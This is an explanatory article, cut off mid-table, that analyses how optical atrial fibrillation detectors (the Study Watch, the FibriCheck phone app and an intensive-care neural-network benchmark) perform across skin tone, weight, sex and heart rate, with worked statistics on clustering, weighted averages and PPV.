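The watch works well on four of the five people in both scenarios, but the interval-level sensitivity is 67.5 percent in one and 95.5 percent in the other. If one flagged interval is enough to identify a person, the person-level sensitivity is 100 percent in both. The interval-level sensitivity would also be 67.5 percent if the watch missed about a third of each person's AF, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the watch works poorly on one person or on the whole group.

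In real data, time in AF can be divided even more unequally among participants. The Pulsewatch trial, described in *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection in Older Adults After Stroke*, found AF in six participants. Their time in AF ranged from 16 to 1,712 minutes, and one person accounted for 57 percent of the group's total. Counting people instead of minutes avoids this problem but leaves very small numbers. The Pulsewatch system identified three of the five people with AF who wore the watch, a sensitivity of 60 percent (confidence interval 15 to 95 percent).

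esanum reports that the Study Watch had a person-level sensitivity of 90.6 percent and a specificity of 60.8 percent. These percentages are consistent with correctly classifying 29 of 32 people with AF and 48 of 79 without it, which matches the total of 111 participants. If so, the watch wrongly flagged 31 of the 79 people without AF, even though it classified 98.1 percent of non-AF intervals correctly. Over hundreds of intervals, even a small error rate per interval gives each person many chances of a false alarm.

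### The design effect

Intervals from the same person tend to have similar results, because the wrist, the fit of the band and the heart rhythm stay much the same. A hundred intervals from one person therefore provide less information about a group than one interval from each of a hundred people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of intervals per person and ρ is the within-person correlation, which is 0 if a person's intervals are no more alike than intervals from different people, and 1 if all of a person's intervals have the same result. Dividing the number of intervals by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent intervals that would give the same precision.

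In the first scenario above, a standard estimate of ρ is 0.58. The five people average 80 AF intervals each, so the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.58, or about 47, and the 400 intervals provide about as much information as 8.5 independent ones.

Unequal AF time makes the loss worse. A common correction replaces the simple average m with one that weights each person by their number of intervals:

m = (180² + 120² + 60² + 30² + 10²) / 400 = 128.5

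The design effect then rises to about 75. The table shows how this changes the confidence interval around 67.5 percent, using an approximation that is crude for such small samples.

| Calculation | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all 400 intervals as independent | 400 | 63 to 72% |
| Allowing for correlation, with equal AF time | 8.5 | 36 to 99% |
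| Allowing for correlation, with the actual AF time | 5.3 | 28 to 100% |

Judging by the first row, a true sensitivity of 97 percent would seem impossible. The data in the last row are compatible with it, and the effective sample size there is close to five, the number of people.

The published results show that clustering was strong in the real study. At least 65,000 of the intervals contained no AF, even if every participant who had any AF was in AF the whole time. But the confidence interval for specificity is about as wide as 800 independent intervals would give, which implies a design effect of at least 80. The confidence interval for sensitivity is about as wide as 200 independent intervals would give. If Black participants supplied 3.7 percent of that information, their sensitivity estimate would be based on the equivalent of seven or eight independent intervals.

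The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore a reason to test the watch on more Black patients, but a poor estimate of how much worse it works on them. According to the registry entry, Poh and colleagues planned from the start to compare subgroups. That makes the result somewhat more credible than if they had chosen the comparison after seeing the data, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

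### Is skin tone the cause?

In an interview with Borfitz (2024), published in *Smartwatch Could Reduce Fallout From False-Positive AFib Readouts*, Ghanbari attributed the lower performance to skin tone. He described a "slight decrease" in people with darker skin compared with those with very light skin, and explained that the method depends on light. His explanation is plausible because melanin weakens the green pulse signal. But a fall in sensitivity from 97.2 to 67.5 percent is hard to call slight, so he may have been referring to a comparison other than the one by race.

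The figures are broken down by race, so they cannot establish that skin tone caused the lower sensitivity. With so few people in AF, chance differences in behavior could also matter. For example, if one Black participant had most of their AF while exercising hard or wearing a loose band, the subgroup's sensitivity could fall for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

A better test would measure skin tone under the watch, check whether the pulse signal was weak during the missed intervals, and compare how many intervals the software could not analyze. In their phone app study, Sollee and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of skin tone because they grouped participants by Fitzpatrick type instead of race.

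The network's training may have contributed to the lower sensitivity. The network could learn the rhythm of AF from ECG recordings, but it could learn how a weak optical signal distorts that rhythm only from the optical recordings that Verily used for tuning. The FDA summary does not describe the skin tones of the people who supplied those optical recordings.

### Does missing some intervals matter?

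Ghanbari told Borfitz that the missed intervals do not delay diagnosis, because clinically significant AF usually lasts a long time and the watch eventually detected it in all patients. The University of Michigan also reports that the watch still detected AF in the participants with darker skin. However, the person-level sensitivity of 90.6 percent suggests that the optical detector missed about three of the 32 people with AF. Those three may not have had dark skin, and Ghanbari may have been counting only long episodes.

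His argument holds for long episodes. If the watch had a 67.5 percent chance of flagging each AF interval, independently of the others, it would flag at least one of the four intervals in an hour of AF 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.325⁴). But misses on the same wrist are not independent. Person A in the example, whose chance is only 31 percent per interval, has a 77 percent chance of at least one flag after an hour and a 99.9 percent chance after five hours.

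The watch is more likely to miss short episodes because they fill fewer of its intervals. In the Pulsewatch trial, none of the six people with AF had an episode longer than 30 minutes, so no episode could fill more than one or two of the Study Watch's intervals. At a sensitivity of 67.5 percent, the watch would miss an episode that fills one interval about a third of the time. Participants in the Study Watch trial already had an AF diagnosis, and one way to qualify was to have spent at least a quarter of a recent recording in AF. Their episodes may have been easier to detect than those of people a watch screens for the first time.

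Missed intervals also lower the estimate of AF burden, even when the diagnosis is correct. A person who spends 20 percent of the time in AF would appear to spend about 13.5 percent in it if the watch detected only 67.5 percent of their AF intervals and raised no false alarms. Doctors may use AF burden to judge whether a treatment is working, and according to esanum, it is related to symptoms, heart failure and the risk of stroke. Burden estimates agreed well on average across the study, but this is weak evidence of accuracy in Black participants, who probably contributed little of the data.

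### Later tests

The FDA cleared the watch for home use in July 2022, more than a year before Poh and colleagues published their results. Verily (2022) announced that a version called the Zio Watch would come to market in 2023 with software from iRhythm. That software uses a different neural network, which iRhythm tested on data from the same study. The network had a lower sensitivity, 93.6 percent, and a higher specificity, 99.1 percent. The test involved no new participants, so it could not make up for the small number of Black patients.

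Verily later planned a similar study of a newer device, the Watch Cardio, but withdrew it without enrolling anyone, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Verily Watch Cardio (AF and ECG) Study*. The study's rules would have let investigators exclude people with discolored wrists, for example from tattoos, but did not mention natural skin tone.

The result for Black participants also applies to one version of the software. In clinic tests listed in the FDA summary, sensitivity was 85 percent for the previous version and 98.3 percent for the version cleared in 2022. Because sensitivity changed so much between versions, the gap between groups could be much smaller, or larger, with a newer network or sensor.

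## How an overall sensitivity of 96% contained 80% in dark skin: the FibriCheck study

FibriCheck, an app that reads the pulse through a phone's camera, detected 96.3 percent of AF recordings in a study of 236 patients, but only 79.6 percent of those from patients with dark skin. Sollee and colleagues mention the lower sensitivity in their abstract but don't give the number there. The percentages in the article are detailed enough to work out how the overall sensitivity could be so much higher.

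### Ten recordings per patient

Sollee and colleagues recruited cardiology patients, with a median age of 65, at three American and two Belgian hospitals. Each patient held a fingertip over the cameras of eight iPhones and two Samsung phones in turn, for 60 seconds each. Staff took a 12-lead ECG during the third and eighth recordings, and at least two heart rhythm specialists read each ECG. The researchers left out anyone whose two ECGs showed different rhythms, so each patient counted as in AF for all ten recordings or for none. Sixty of the 236 patients were in AF.

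The app runs three convolutional networks. The first detects noise and rejects the recording if more than half of it is unusable. The second locates the heartbeats. The third, which the company trained on more than a million labeled recordings, classifies the rhythm as regular, possible AF or unclassified. The analysis counted an "unclassified" result for a patient in AF as a miss, just like a "regular" result.

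Ten recordings from each of 236 patients would make 2,360, but 18 were missing, 99 came from patients with atrial flutter, and 48 were still too poor to use after up to three attempts. That left 2,195 recordings. Qompium, which makes FibriCheck, sponsored the study by Sollee and colleagues.

The researchers wanted 15 to 20 percent of patients to have Fitzpatrick type IV skin or darker, and they reached 20 percent. They also wanted half of the patients to be in AF, but only a quarter were. They set no target for patients with both dark skin and AF, the only patients who could show whether the app misses AF in dark skin.

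### How the groups combine

Sollee and colleagues published percentages for each skin tone group but not counts, so the recording counts in this table are reconstructed. They reproduce the published sensitivities and add up to the overall result.

| Skin type | Patients | AF recordings | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity | Share of all AF recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 160 | 456 | 445 | 11 | 97.6% | 79.6% |
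| III and IV | 44 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 100% | 11.9% |
| V and VI | 32 | 49 | 39 | 10 | 79.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 236 | 573 | 552 | 21 | 96.3% | 100% |

The number of AF recordings detected in each group is the group's sensitivity (s) times its number of AF recordings (n). Adding the three groups and dividing by the total number of AF recordings (N) gives the overall sensitivity:

overall sensitivity = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + s₃n₃) / N = s₁ × (n₁/N) + s₂ × (n₂/N) + s₃ × (n₃/N)

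The overall sensitivity is an average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the AF recordings. Types I and II contribute 77.66 percentage points, types III and IV 11.87, and types V and VI 6.81, for a total of 96.34%.

Patients with dark skin supplied about 9 percent of the AF recordings but nearly half of the misses. Their effect on the total was still small. Without them, the sensitivity would have been 97.9 percent (513 of 524), so including them lowered it by only 1.6 points. That is their weight multiplied by the gap between them and everyone else:

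0.086 × (97.9 − 79.6) = 1.6

Depending on how many AF recordings the app missed in patients with dark skin, the overall sensitivity could have ranged only from 89.5 percent, if it had missed all of them, to 98.1 percent, if it had missed none.

A group's weight in the overall sensitivity depends on how many of its members have AF as well as on how many enroll. Patients with dark skin made up 13.6 percent of the study, but only about five of the 32 were in AF, compared with about 48 of the 160 patients with skin types I and II. One reason is that the Belgian hospitals contributed many patients with AF and almost none with dark skin. Of the 78 patients from outside the United States, only one had type V or VI skin, and nearly 80 percent had a history of AF, compared with 54 percent of the American patients. If a third of the AF recordings had come from patients with dark skin and the sensitivity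 in each group had stayed the same, the overall sensitivity would have been about 92 percent.

Sensitivity was 95.1 percent in the American patients and 98.0 percent in the others, but skin tone could explain most of this gap. The published percentages imply about 16 misses in 326 American AF recordings. If all 49 recordings from patients with dark skin were American, removing them leaves 6 misses in 277, or a sensitivity of 97.8 percent, which is almost the same as in the other patients.

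### Why accuracy hid the misses

The app's accuracy in patients with dark skin was 96.3 percent, which happens to be the same number as its overall sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of all recordings that the app classifies correctly, whether or not they show AF. It is also a weighted average, where p is the share of recordings that show AF:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Patients with dark skin had about 297 usable recordings, about 248 without AF and 49 with it. The app correctly classified 247 of the 248 without AF and 39 of the 49 with AF, for a total of 286 out of 297. An app that never reported AF would have been right 248 times, an accuracy of 83.5 percent.

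The rarer AF is, the less missed cases lower accuracy. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 79.6 percent and specificity at 99.6 percent, as in patients with dark skin, and only the share of recordings that show AF changes.

| Share of recordings showing AF | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% |
| 16.5% (as in the study) | 96.3% |
| 6% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 99.4% |

The app misses one in five AF recordings in every row of the table. Its accuracy would still look nearly perfect in a screening program for the general public, because few people screened would have AF.

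The results for patients who had had a stroke show the same problem. Accuracy was similar in these patients and the rest (97.6 and 98.7 percent), but sensitivity was 89.9 percent compared with 97.4 percent. Sollee and colleagues nevertheless list stroke among the conditions that did not affect the app's performance.

Qompium had made claims about skin tone before these sensitivities came out. The company's announcement, carried in DAIC's *FibriCheck Enters US Market with FDA Clearance* (2024), cites 99 percent accuracy in this trial and "equal performance across different comorbidities and skin tones". The company's entry on a British government purchasing site, Digital Marketplace's *FibriCheck*, claims "consistent accuracy levels" across the Fitzpatrick scale.

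Those claims may rest on other tests, and they are defensible as statements about accuracy even on this study's data. The confidence intervals for accuracy just overlap, at 98.0 to 99.2 percent in patients with types I and II and 93.4 to 98.1 percent in those with types V and VI. The intervals for sensitivity were 95.7 to 98.8 percent and 65.7 to 89.8 percent, a gap of almost 6 percentage points.

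Doctors would not have learned of the lower sensitivity in dark skin from the FDA's published summary either. The FDA cleared this version of the app in June 2024 based on the same trial. The summary, which Innolitics reposts, lists a "skin tone quality verification" among the laboratory tests but gives no results by skin tone. It describes the clinical results only as in line with those of the previous version.

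### About five patients

The 49 AF recordings from patients with dark skin came from very few people. Each patient could supply at most ten, so there were at least five patients, and probably not many more, since patients in AF averaged 9.6 usable recordings each. The published confidence interval is what 49 independent recordings would give, so the real uncertainty is larger, as it was with the Study Watch.

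The ten misses came from at least two of the five or so patients. The app made no errors on one of the phones, the iPhone 13 Pro, so it can have missed any one patient at most nine times.

Chance is a much more plausible explanation if two of the five patients with dark skin had missed recordings than if all five did. The other 55 patients with AF had 11 misses in total, so at most 11 of them had a missed recording. Suppose 11 of them did, along with two of the five patients with dark skin. If skin tone made no difference, at least two of the five would have a missed recording by chance about three times in ten. If all five had missed recordings, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a thousand. Sollee and colleagues do not report the misses by patient.

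There is no sign that the software rejected far more recordings from dark skin. About 23 of the 320 possible recordings in that group (7 percent) were not analysed, the same share as in the whole study. However, this figure also includes recordings that were lost or showed flutter, and the article does not report how often patients in each group had to repeat a recording.

### Weight, stroke and a slow pulse

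With so few patients, any other trait they shared could have caused the misses. Obesity is the obvious candidate because sensitivity was 93.7 percent (15 misses in 238 recordings) in patients with a BMI of 30 or more and 98.2 percent (6 misses in 335) in the rest. However, an intensive-care benchmark described in the next section found the opposite pattern.

Sollee and colleagues do not break the results down by skin tone and weight together. However, at least four of the 21 misses must have come from patients with both dark skin and obesity, because patients with dark skin had 10 misses and patients with obesity had 15.

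Obesity alone cannot explain the low sensitivity in dark skin. However much the two groups overlapped, the app detected at least 94 percent of the AF recordings from patients who had obesity but not dark skin. Skin tone could, however, explain most of the apparent effect of obesity. If all the patients with dark skin and AF also had obesity, the app missed 5 of the 189 AF recordings from the other patients with obesity. That is a sensitivity of 97.4 percent, close to the 98.2 percent in patients without obesity.

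A history of stroke could overlap with dark skin in the same way. The app missed eight of the 79 AF recordings from patients with a previous stroke, and those 79 recordings came from about eight people. Some or all of the eight missed recordings could be among the ten missed in dark skin.

A slow pulse is another possible explanation, which the study did not examine. Health Technology Wales' *Smartphone based photoplethysmography for the detection and monitoring of atrial fibrillation* (2025) describes a test of FibriCheck in 50 patients having a procedure to treat AF. The app's sensitivity was 85.2 percent when the heart rate was below 60 beats a minute and 99.0 percent when it was between 60 and 100. A 60-second recording of a slow pulse contains fewer intervals between beats, so there is less irregularity to detect. Patients in the FibriCheck study made all ten recordings within minutes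 of one another, so a patient with a slow pulse on the first phone probably had one on most of the others.

### Technician review

The study also tested review by a trained technician as a remedy. The technician reviewed every usable recording within 48 hours, without seeing the app's result or any patient information. The technician looked at the pulse wave, the tachogram and a Poincaré plot, which shows each interval between beats against the one before it. The points cluster tightly in a regular rhythm and scatter in AF. If the technician and the app disagreed, the technician's reading became the final result.

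With review, sensitivity rose from 79.6 to 93.8 percent in patients with dark skin and from 96.3 to 99.0 percent overall. The counts of misses in the next table are again reconstructed, and the second analysis includes one fewer recording from a patient with dark skin.

| Skin type | Missed by the app | Missed after review | Specificity of the app | Specificity after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
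| I and II | 11 of 456 | 3 of 456 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| III and IV | 0 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| V and VI | 10 of 49 | 3 of 48 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Sollee and colleagues conclude that human review mitigates the effect of skin tone and present it as an advantage over consumer products without it. They are right in absolute terms, because the gap in sensitivity between the lightest and darkest groups shrank from 18 percentage points to between 5 and 6. But review reduced misses by a similar factor in both groups. Patients with dark skin accounted for half of the remaining misses, and their AF recordings were still about nine times as likely to go undetected as those from patients with light skin. This ratio is very imprecise because each group had only three misses.

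Review also raised the number of false alarms from about 11 to 21. The increase matters more where AF is less common than it was among these patients. Sollee and colleagues recalculated the PPV for a base rate of 6 percent. The table shows what their results would mean for 10,000 recordings, of which 600 show AF.

| | App alone | With technician review |
|---|---|---|
| AF recordings detected | 578 | 594 |
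| AF recordings missed | 22 | 6 |
| False alarms | 64 | 122 |
| PPV | 90.1% | 82.9% |

Each additional AF recording detected would bring between three and four more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since a false alarm usually leads to an ECG and a missed case can lead to a stroke.

Review helped patients with dark skin most in this study, and all the extra false alarms seem to have occurred in patients with light or medium skin. At the same base rate of 6 percent, review would lower the PPV from about 89 to 80 percent for types I and II, but would leave it at 93 or 94 percent for types V and VI. But the specificity estimate for dark skin is based on a single false alarm, and the true value could be as low as 97.8 percent.

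Sollee and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in dark skin to melanin, although the app reads the pad of the finger, which is lightly pigmented. But the technician recognized AF in most of the recordings that the app had missed, so the irregular pulse must still have been visible in them. The signal may have been weaker or unusual in shape, but it contained information that the app failed to use. The technician may just have been more willing to call a rhythm AF, as the extra false alarms in lighter skin suggest. In that case, a lower threshold in the software might have detected AF in some of the same recordings without a technician.

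### How far human review can be relied on

One technician read each recording, and Sollee and colleagues did not check whether a second would have agreed. Two other studies give some idea of how much readers vary.

Gruwez, Evens and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Physicians Interpreting Photoplethysmography and Electrocardiography Tracings to Detect Atrial Fibrillation*, asked 65 physicians to classify FibriCheck recordings from 30 patients. From the pulse wave alone, their sensitivity was 88.8 percent and their specificity 86.3 percent. When they also had the tachogram and Poincaré plot, these rose to 95.5 and 92.5 percent. At a base rate of 6 percent, even the better result gives a PPV of only 45 percent. A third of the patients had a normal rhythm with early beats, which made the test harder. However, the researchers made it easier by using only high-quality recordings, so the results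 are limited evidence of how well physicians would read weak signals.

Fernstad, Svennberg and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics*, obtained much better results with a different phone app. In Stockholm, 280 patients made 18,005 recordings at home after treatment to restore a normal rhythm. When flutter was excluded, the human readers had a sensitivity of 99.0 percent and a specificity of 99.7 percent. But two people read every recording, and a third decided when they disagreed. In 2.5 percent of recordings, the first two disagreed about whether the rhythm was normal. That is more than the final error rate, so a single reader would probably have done worse.

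The same study points to an earlier remedy, which is to give people better instructions while they record. After the developers improved the app's instructions partway through the study, the share of unusable recordings fell from 4.4 to 0.04 percent and sensitivity rose from 98.7 to 99.8 percent. Fernstad and colleagues did not list skin tone among the patients' characteristics, so whether better instructions would help most where the signal is weakest remains untested.

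Hiding the app's result from the technician was probably important. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 doctors read ECGs from smartwatches. When the automatic interpretation of an AF recording was wrong, the doctor's odds of also getting it wrong were 32 times as high. A technician who saw the result "regular" beside a recording from a patient with dark skin might well have accepted that result.

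Outside the study, reviewers may never see the recordings in which the app missed AF. Health Technology Wales describes a year-long study of FibriCheck in which technicians checked only the recordings that the app had classified as AF. Checking only those recordings can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed cases, so with such a review, sensitivity in dark skin would have stayed at 79.6 percent or fallen. Users of the consumer version can ask the company's medical experts to review their results, according to its App Store listing, but a person whose AF the app has labeled a regular rhythm has little reason to ask.

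Reviewing every recording is feasible for an app that people use once or twice a day, but it would be much harder for a watch that checks the pulse in the background. At one reading every two hours, a million wearers would produce 12 million recordings a day.

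## Sex, body weight and ethnicity in an intensive-care benchmark

In a benchmark built from intensive-care recordings, a neural network separated AF from other rhythms almost equally well in women and men and in four ethnic groups. It did better in patients with obesity than in those of normal weight, and it did worst at slow heart rates. These results are weaker evidence of equal performance than they appear, because the sensors were not wearables and the scoring method could miss the kind of gap found in the FibriCheck study.

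### The recordings and the networks

The benchmark in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues, March 2026) used 6.4 million 30-second optical recordings from 6,189 patients with an average age of 64. Women made up 44 percent of the patients. By ethnicity, 72 percent were white, 9 percent Black, 4 percent Hispanic and 3 percent Asian, and the hospital had recorded another category or none for the rest. AF appeared in the recordings of 1,132 patients (18 percent).

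The researchers trained two convolutional networks on the pulse wave, the deep XResNet1d101 and the much smaller LeNet1D. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% to choose the best version of each network and 20% for testing. The deep network reached an AUROC of 0.96 for AF and the small one reached 0.94. All the results by group come from the deep network.

It also reached 0.97 on a different dataset, but Moulaeifard and colleagues left out that dataset's recordings of premature beats, the main rhythm disturbance that detectors mistake for AF.

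The rhythm labels came from notes in the patients' medical records. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG* that each recording takes its label from a note written up to 15 minutes later, so some labels will be wrong if AF started or stopped in between. For the first version of the dataset, they removed about 30 percent of the recordings as possibly mislabeled or affected by signal changes. They do not say whether the removals affected all groups equally.

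The table shows the AF results for each group.

| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity with specificity set to at least 80% | Specificity with sensitivity set to at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.95 | 92% | 98% |
| Men | 0.96 | 93% | 98% |
| Normal weight (BMI 18.5 to 24.9) | 0.92 | 89% | 94% |
| Overweight (BMI 25 to 29.9) | 0.92 | 87% | 92% |
| Obesity (BMI 30 or more) | 0.98 | 97% | 99% |
| White | 0.95 | 90% | 97% |
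| Black | 0.96 | 95% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 0.95 | 93% | Not reported |
| Asian | 0.98 | 96% | 99% |
| Heart rate below 60 | 0.88 | 79% | 78% |
| Heart rate 60 to 100 | 0.96 | 93% | 99% |
| Heart rate above 100 | 0.97 | 96% | 97% |

The last two columns use different thresholds, so the network did not achieve 92 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity in women at the same time. At a base rate of 5 percent, 92 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity give a PPV of 19 percent, while 80 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity give a PPV of 68 percent.

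### Few patients behind millions of recordings

The benchmark reports no confidence intervals or patient counts for the groups in the test data, so the next table gives rough estimates. The test data contain a fifth of the patients, which would include about 226 with AF. The table divides them among the groups in proportion to each group's share of all patients, then uses a standard formula to estimate the uncertainty of each AUROC. The formula counts each patient once because recordings from the same person are so alike.

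| Group | Estimated AF patients in the test data | AUROC | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 99 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Men | 127 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| White | 163 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Black | 21 | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 9 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Asian | 6 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The comparison between women and men is fairly informative, but the estimates for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients are too uncertain to rule out clearly worse performance than in white patients. If AF was less common in Black patients, as in most American data, their estimate would be even less certain.

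The network did much worse on atrial flutter, with an AUROC of 0.77. Flutter is harder to detect optically because it often produces a regular pulse. The sex gap was also larger, with an AUROC of 0.84 in women and 0.75 in men. But only 210 patients in the whole dataset had flutter, so the test data would have contained about 42. By the same calculation, the true gap could be from 0.07 in men's favor to 0.25 in women's. The AUROC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.74 in white patients, but the figure for Black patients probably comes from about four people.

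### Slow hearts and body weight

Heart rate affected the network's performance more than sex or ethnicity did. Like FibriCheck, the network did worse when the pulse was slow, probably because each recording contained fewer beats.

The mix of non-AF rhythms may have widened the gap. Among patients with fast heart rates, most recordings without AF would show sinus tachycardia, a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. Its steady beat is easy to tell from AF.

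The result for weight is the opposite of FibriCheck's, in which sensitivity was lower in patients with obesity. It also conflicts with the simulations of wrist sensors, which predicted a weaker signal with obesity. If each weight group made up about a third of the patients, the gap between 0.92 and 0.98 would be larger than chance usually produces.

Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest that obesity changes the stiffness of the arteries and the shape of the pulse wave in ways that help the network. Blood flow could also contribute. In *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*, Fine, Branan and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which people with a higher BMI had more blood flow in the skin of the forearm or around the fingernails. But most studies they reviewed also found fewer capillaries per unit area of skin, and they knew of few experiments that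 had measured how obesity affects the optical signal itself.

Other differences between the patients are at least as plausible an explanation. The network also did worse in patients of normal weight on tasks unrelated to AF. For example, its AUROC for recognizing a ventricular pacemaker rhythm was 0.65 in those patients and 0.95 in patients with obesity. Patients of normal weight may have been older or sicker, or their hearts may have beaten more slowly during AF. The benchmark does not adjust for any of these differences.

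The FibriCheck result has a similar weakness, because skin tone could explain most of the apparent effect of obesity. Neither study therefore shows that body weight itself makes AF easier or harder to detect.

### Sex

AF is somewhat more common in men. In Rooney and colleagues' ECG patch study of older adults, for example, the rates were 3.3 percent in white men and 2.5 percent in white women.

With the example detector used earlier (95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity), base rates of 3.3 percent in men and 2.5 percent in women give PPVs of 76 and 71 percent. Even if a watch worked identically in both sexes, a slightly higher share of women's alerts would therefore be false. Age has a much larger effect on the base rate, and so on PPV. Rooney's figures do not show how large the sex difference is in younger adults, who made up 88 percent of the Fitbit trial's participants.

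In that trial, women were 71 percent of the participants, but men made up a larger share of the people who received alerts than of the participants as a whole. Lubitz and colleagues found a similar PPV in men and women. Only four of the 225 alerts they could check were false. If half of those alerts had gone to women and all four false ones had gone to one sex, the PPVs would still have been 96 and 100 percent.

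The trial is therefore good evidence against a large sex difference in the PPV of repeat alerts. It doesn't show whether the device detects AF equally well in women and men, because PPV doesn't account for missed cases. The pooled analysis by Barrera and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it did not break down sensitivity by sex.

#### Differences in the pulse signal

*A Multimodal System for Comprehensive Cardiovascular Monitoring* states that women typically have smaller arteries and a higher resting heart rate than men. Smaller arteries could weaken the pulse signal. A faster pulse could help detection slightly, because each recording would contain more beats.

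The evidence on signal strength is limited. *In-Ear SpO2*, a study of 14 people, found that the pulsing part of the infrared signal was on average 30 percent smaller in women than in men at the finger and 44 percent smaller in the ear canal, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers could find the peaks in even the weakest ear signals.

The timing and shape of the pulse wave also differ between men and women. Dehghanojamahalleh and Kaya (2019), in *Sex-Related Differences in Photoplethysmography Signals Measured From Finger and Toe*, recorded 39 women and 41 men with an average age of about 25. The pulse took longer to reach the finger in men, even after the researchers divided the delay by height. They attribute this to stiffer arteries in women, which carry the pulse faster. Sex was also related to the shape of the wave at the finger, but not significantly to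 its timing or shape at the toe.

A constant delay has no effect on a detector that uses the time between beats. If two heartbeats occur at times t₁ and t₂ and each pulse arrives d milliseconds later, the measured interval is:

(t₂ + d) − (t₁ + d) = t₂ − t₁

The shape of the pulse wave could matter more, because a network given the whole wave can learn features that are more common in one sex. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) reports that a network identified a person's sex from the pulse wave with 71 percent accuracy. Networks given an ECG do considerably better, so the optical signal seems to contain less information about sex. The experiment did not test whether this information affects AF detection.

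#### Who took part in the tests

The share of women varies widely between validation studies. The Fitbit trial and the intensive-care benchmark included many women, but some of the small datasets used to develop and compare algorithms include very few. Charlton, Kotzen and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting beats in the photoplethysmogram*, tested software on two sets of wristband recordings, each from 15 people, three of them women. The clean Samsung recordings described earlier came mostly from men, and the extra set that Bashar and colleagues used to check for false alarms came entirely from men.

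### Why no ethnic gap appeared

The AUROC for AF varied little across the four ethnic groups, from 0.95 to 0.98. Sensitivity at 80 percent specificity was higher in Black patients than in white patients, the reverse of the Study Watch result. A gap could exist in wearables without appearing in this benchmark, for several reasons besides the small number of patients.

The sensors differed from those in wrist-worn devices. Charlton and colleagues report that recordings in the same hospital database came mostly from the finger. The underside of a finger has much less melanin than the back of the wrist, but the FibriCheck result shows that fingertip measurement does not guarantee equal sensitivity.

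Bedside pulse oximeters also use red and infrared light, which melanin absorbs less than the green light of most watches. Fine and colleagues cite a test of a green-light wrist monitor by Preejith and colleagues, in which the average heart-rate error was 1.0 beats a minute on fair skin and 10.9 on dark skin. Longer wavelengths may not remove the effect completely. Fine and colleagues also review a study by Fallow and colleagues, who recorded 22 people near the wrist and found a lower AC/DC ratio in skin type V than in lighter skin at all four wavelengths tested, including infrared.

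Patients in intensive care also move much less than people wearing a watch. Charlton and colleagues measured how well software finds individual beats by the F₁ score, which combines the share of true beats found (Se) with the share of detected beats that are real (PPV):

F₁ = 2 × PPV × Se / (PPV + Se)

The same software had a median F₁ score of 98.5 percent on hospital recordings from adults and 72.1 percent on wristband recordings during walking. A weak signal is easier to read when there is little movement. Severe illness could also hide a difference between groups if poor circulation weakened the signal in patients of every skin tone.

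The benchmark compares patients by ethnicity, not skin tone. Its Asian group combines patients whom the hospital recorded as Chinese, Indian, Cambodian, Filipino or Korean, among others. Its white group includes patients recorded as Middle Eastern or Brazilian. An average for either group could hide a difference between its lighter- and darker-skinned members.

The optical signal can contain some information about skin tone. According to the *Good Practice Guide*, software that analyzed recordings from 823 people predicted their exact Fitzpatrick type 55 percent of the time and came within one type 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because guessing type III for everyone would be within one type for anyone with type II, III or IV.

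#### The researchers' explanation

Moulaeifard and colleagues contrast their finding with the known errors of pulse oximeters in Black patients. An oximeter compares two colors of light, whereas their network used a single optical signal, which they suggest makes it less prone to bias. This could plausibly explain why their result differs from those for oximetry, but not why it differs from those for the Study Watch or FibriCheck, which also look for an irregular pulse and do not depend on the ratio between two colors.

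They also cite as support the study by Charlton and colleagues, which compared beat-finding software on 100 Black and 100 white intensive-care patients. Five of the eight best programs had lower F₁ scores in white patients, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best program overall scored 98.5 percent in Black patients and 97.5 percent in white patients.

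This support is not independent, because both studies took their patients from MIMIC-III, a database covering a single American hospital. The beat-finding test also accepted any beat within 150 milliseconds of the matching beat on the ECG. A peak marked 100 milliseconds late would therefore count as correct, although such errors can make a regular pulse look irregular.

The beat-finding programs also performed worse during AF. The eight best had F₁ scores of 99.4 to 99.7 percent in patients with a normal rhythm but 91.8 to 97.1 percent in patients with AF, mainly because they missed beats. Charlton and colleagues compared Black and white patients in a separate analysis, so their results do not show whether performance fell by the same amount in both groups during AF.

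### Equal AUROCs with unequal sensitivity

Two groups with equal AUROCs can have very different sensitivities if a device uses the same threshold for both. The next table shows invented scores for two groups. Every score in group B is 0.25 lower than the matching score in group A, as might happen if group B's signals were weaker. The device flags scores of 0.65 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
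| Scores of AF recordings | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 |
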